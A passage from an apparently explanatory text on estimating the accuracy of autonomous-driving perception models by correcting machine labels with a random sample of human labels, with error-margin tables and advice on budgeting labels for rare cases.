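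The 99,000 frames without human labels contribute only about 0.1 points to the margin of error. Almost all of the rest comes from the 1,000, and it depends on how often the human labels change the verdict on a frame. Both rows of the table fit the figures of 97% and 94%:

| Verdicts that human labels change, out of 1,000 | Margin with human labels only | Margin with λ = 1 | Margin with the best λ |
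|---|---|---|---|
| 30 from right to wrong | ±1.5 points | ±1.1 points | ±1.1 points |
| 50 from right to wrong, 20 from wrong to right | ±1.5 points | ±1.6 points | ±1.4 points |

In the top row, the 100,000 machine labels improve the estimate as much as about 900 extra human labels would. At the Cityscapes rate of an hour and a half per frame, that saves about 1,350 hours of work. In the bottom row, the machine labels are too unreliable to help much. Giving them full weight makes the estimate worse than ignoring them would, but a well-chosen λ prevents this. These margins assume that the frames are independent, so the 1,000 frames should come from many different drives.

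The correction fixes the average but doesn't change the individual labels. A developer who wants to know which of the 100,000 frames contain a missed pedestrian still has only the machine labels, with their systematic errors. Any mistakes people made when labelling the 1,000 frames also affect the estimate.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

A tester who can pay for 1,500 human labels could use 1,000 on random frames and correct the machine labels with them to get the average accuracy. The other 500 could go to frames chosen for finding mistakes, some with high uncertainty and some with high surprise, so that they don't all show the same fault. The tester should leave these 500 out of the average unless they were drawn with known probabilities and are weighted accordingly.

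A random sample is likely to miss examples of rare rules. If a rule applies to one frame in 10,000, the collection contains about ten examples, and a random sample of 1,000 frames has only a 10% chance of including any. If it includes none, the correction provides no information about that rule. But if ranking the frames by surprise puts all ten in the top 500, the people checking those frames will see them all. Searching the machine labels can also find examples of a category that somebody thinks to look for, such as trains, provided the labelling model recognises it. The poor results for riders and motorcycles in BDD suggest that one shouldn't rely on this.

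A network that has learned to follow the car in front would probably pass all these checks. Its neuron outputs look familiar on ordinary roads, so the checks would not flag those frames. The tester would have to search the footage deliberately for cases where the car in front turns off the road.
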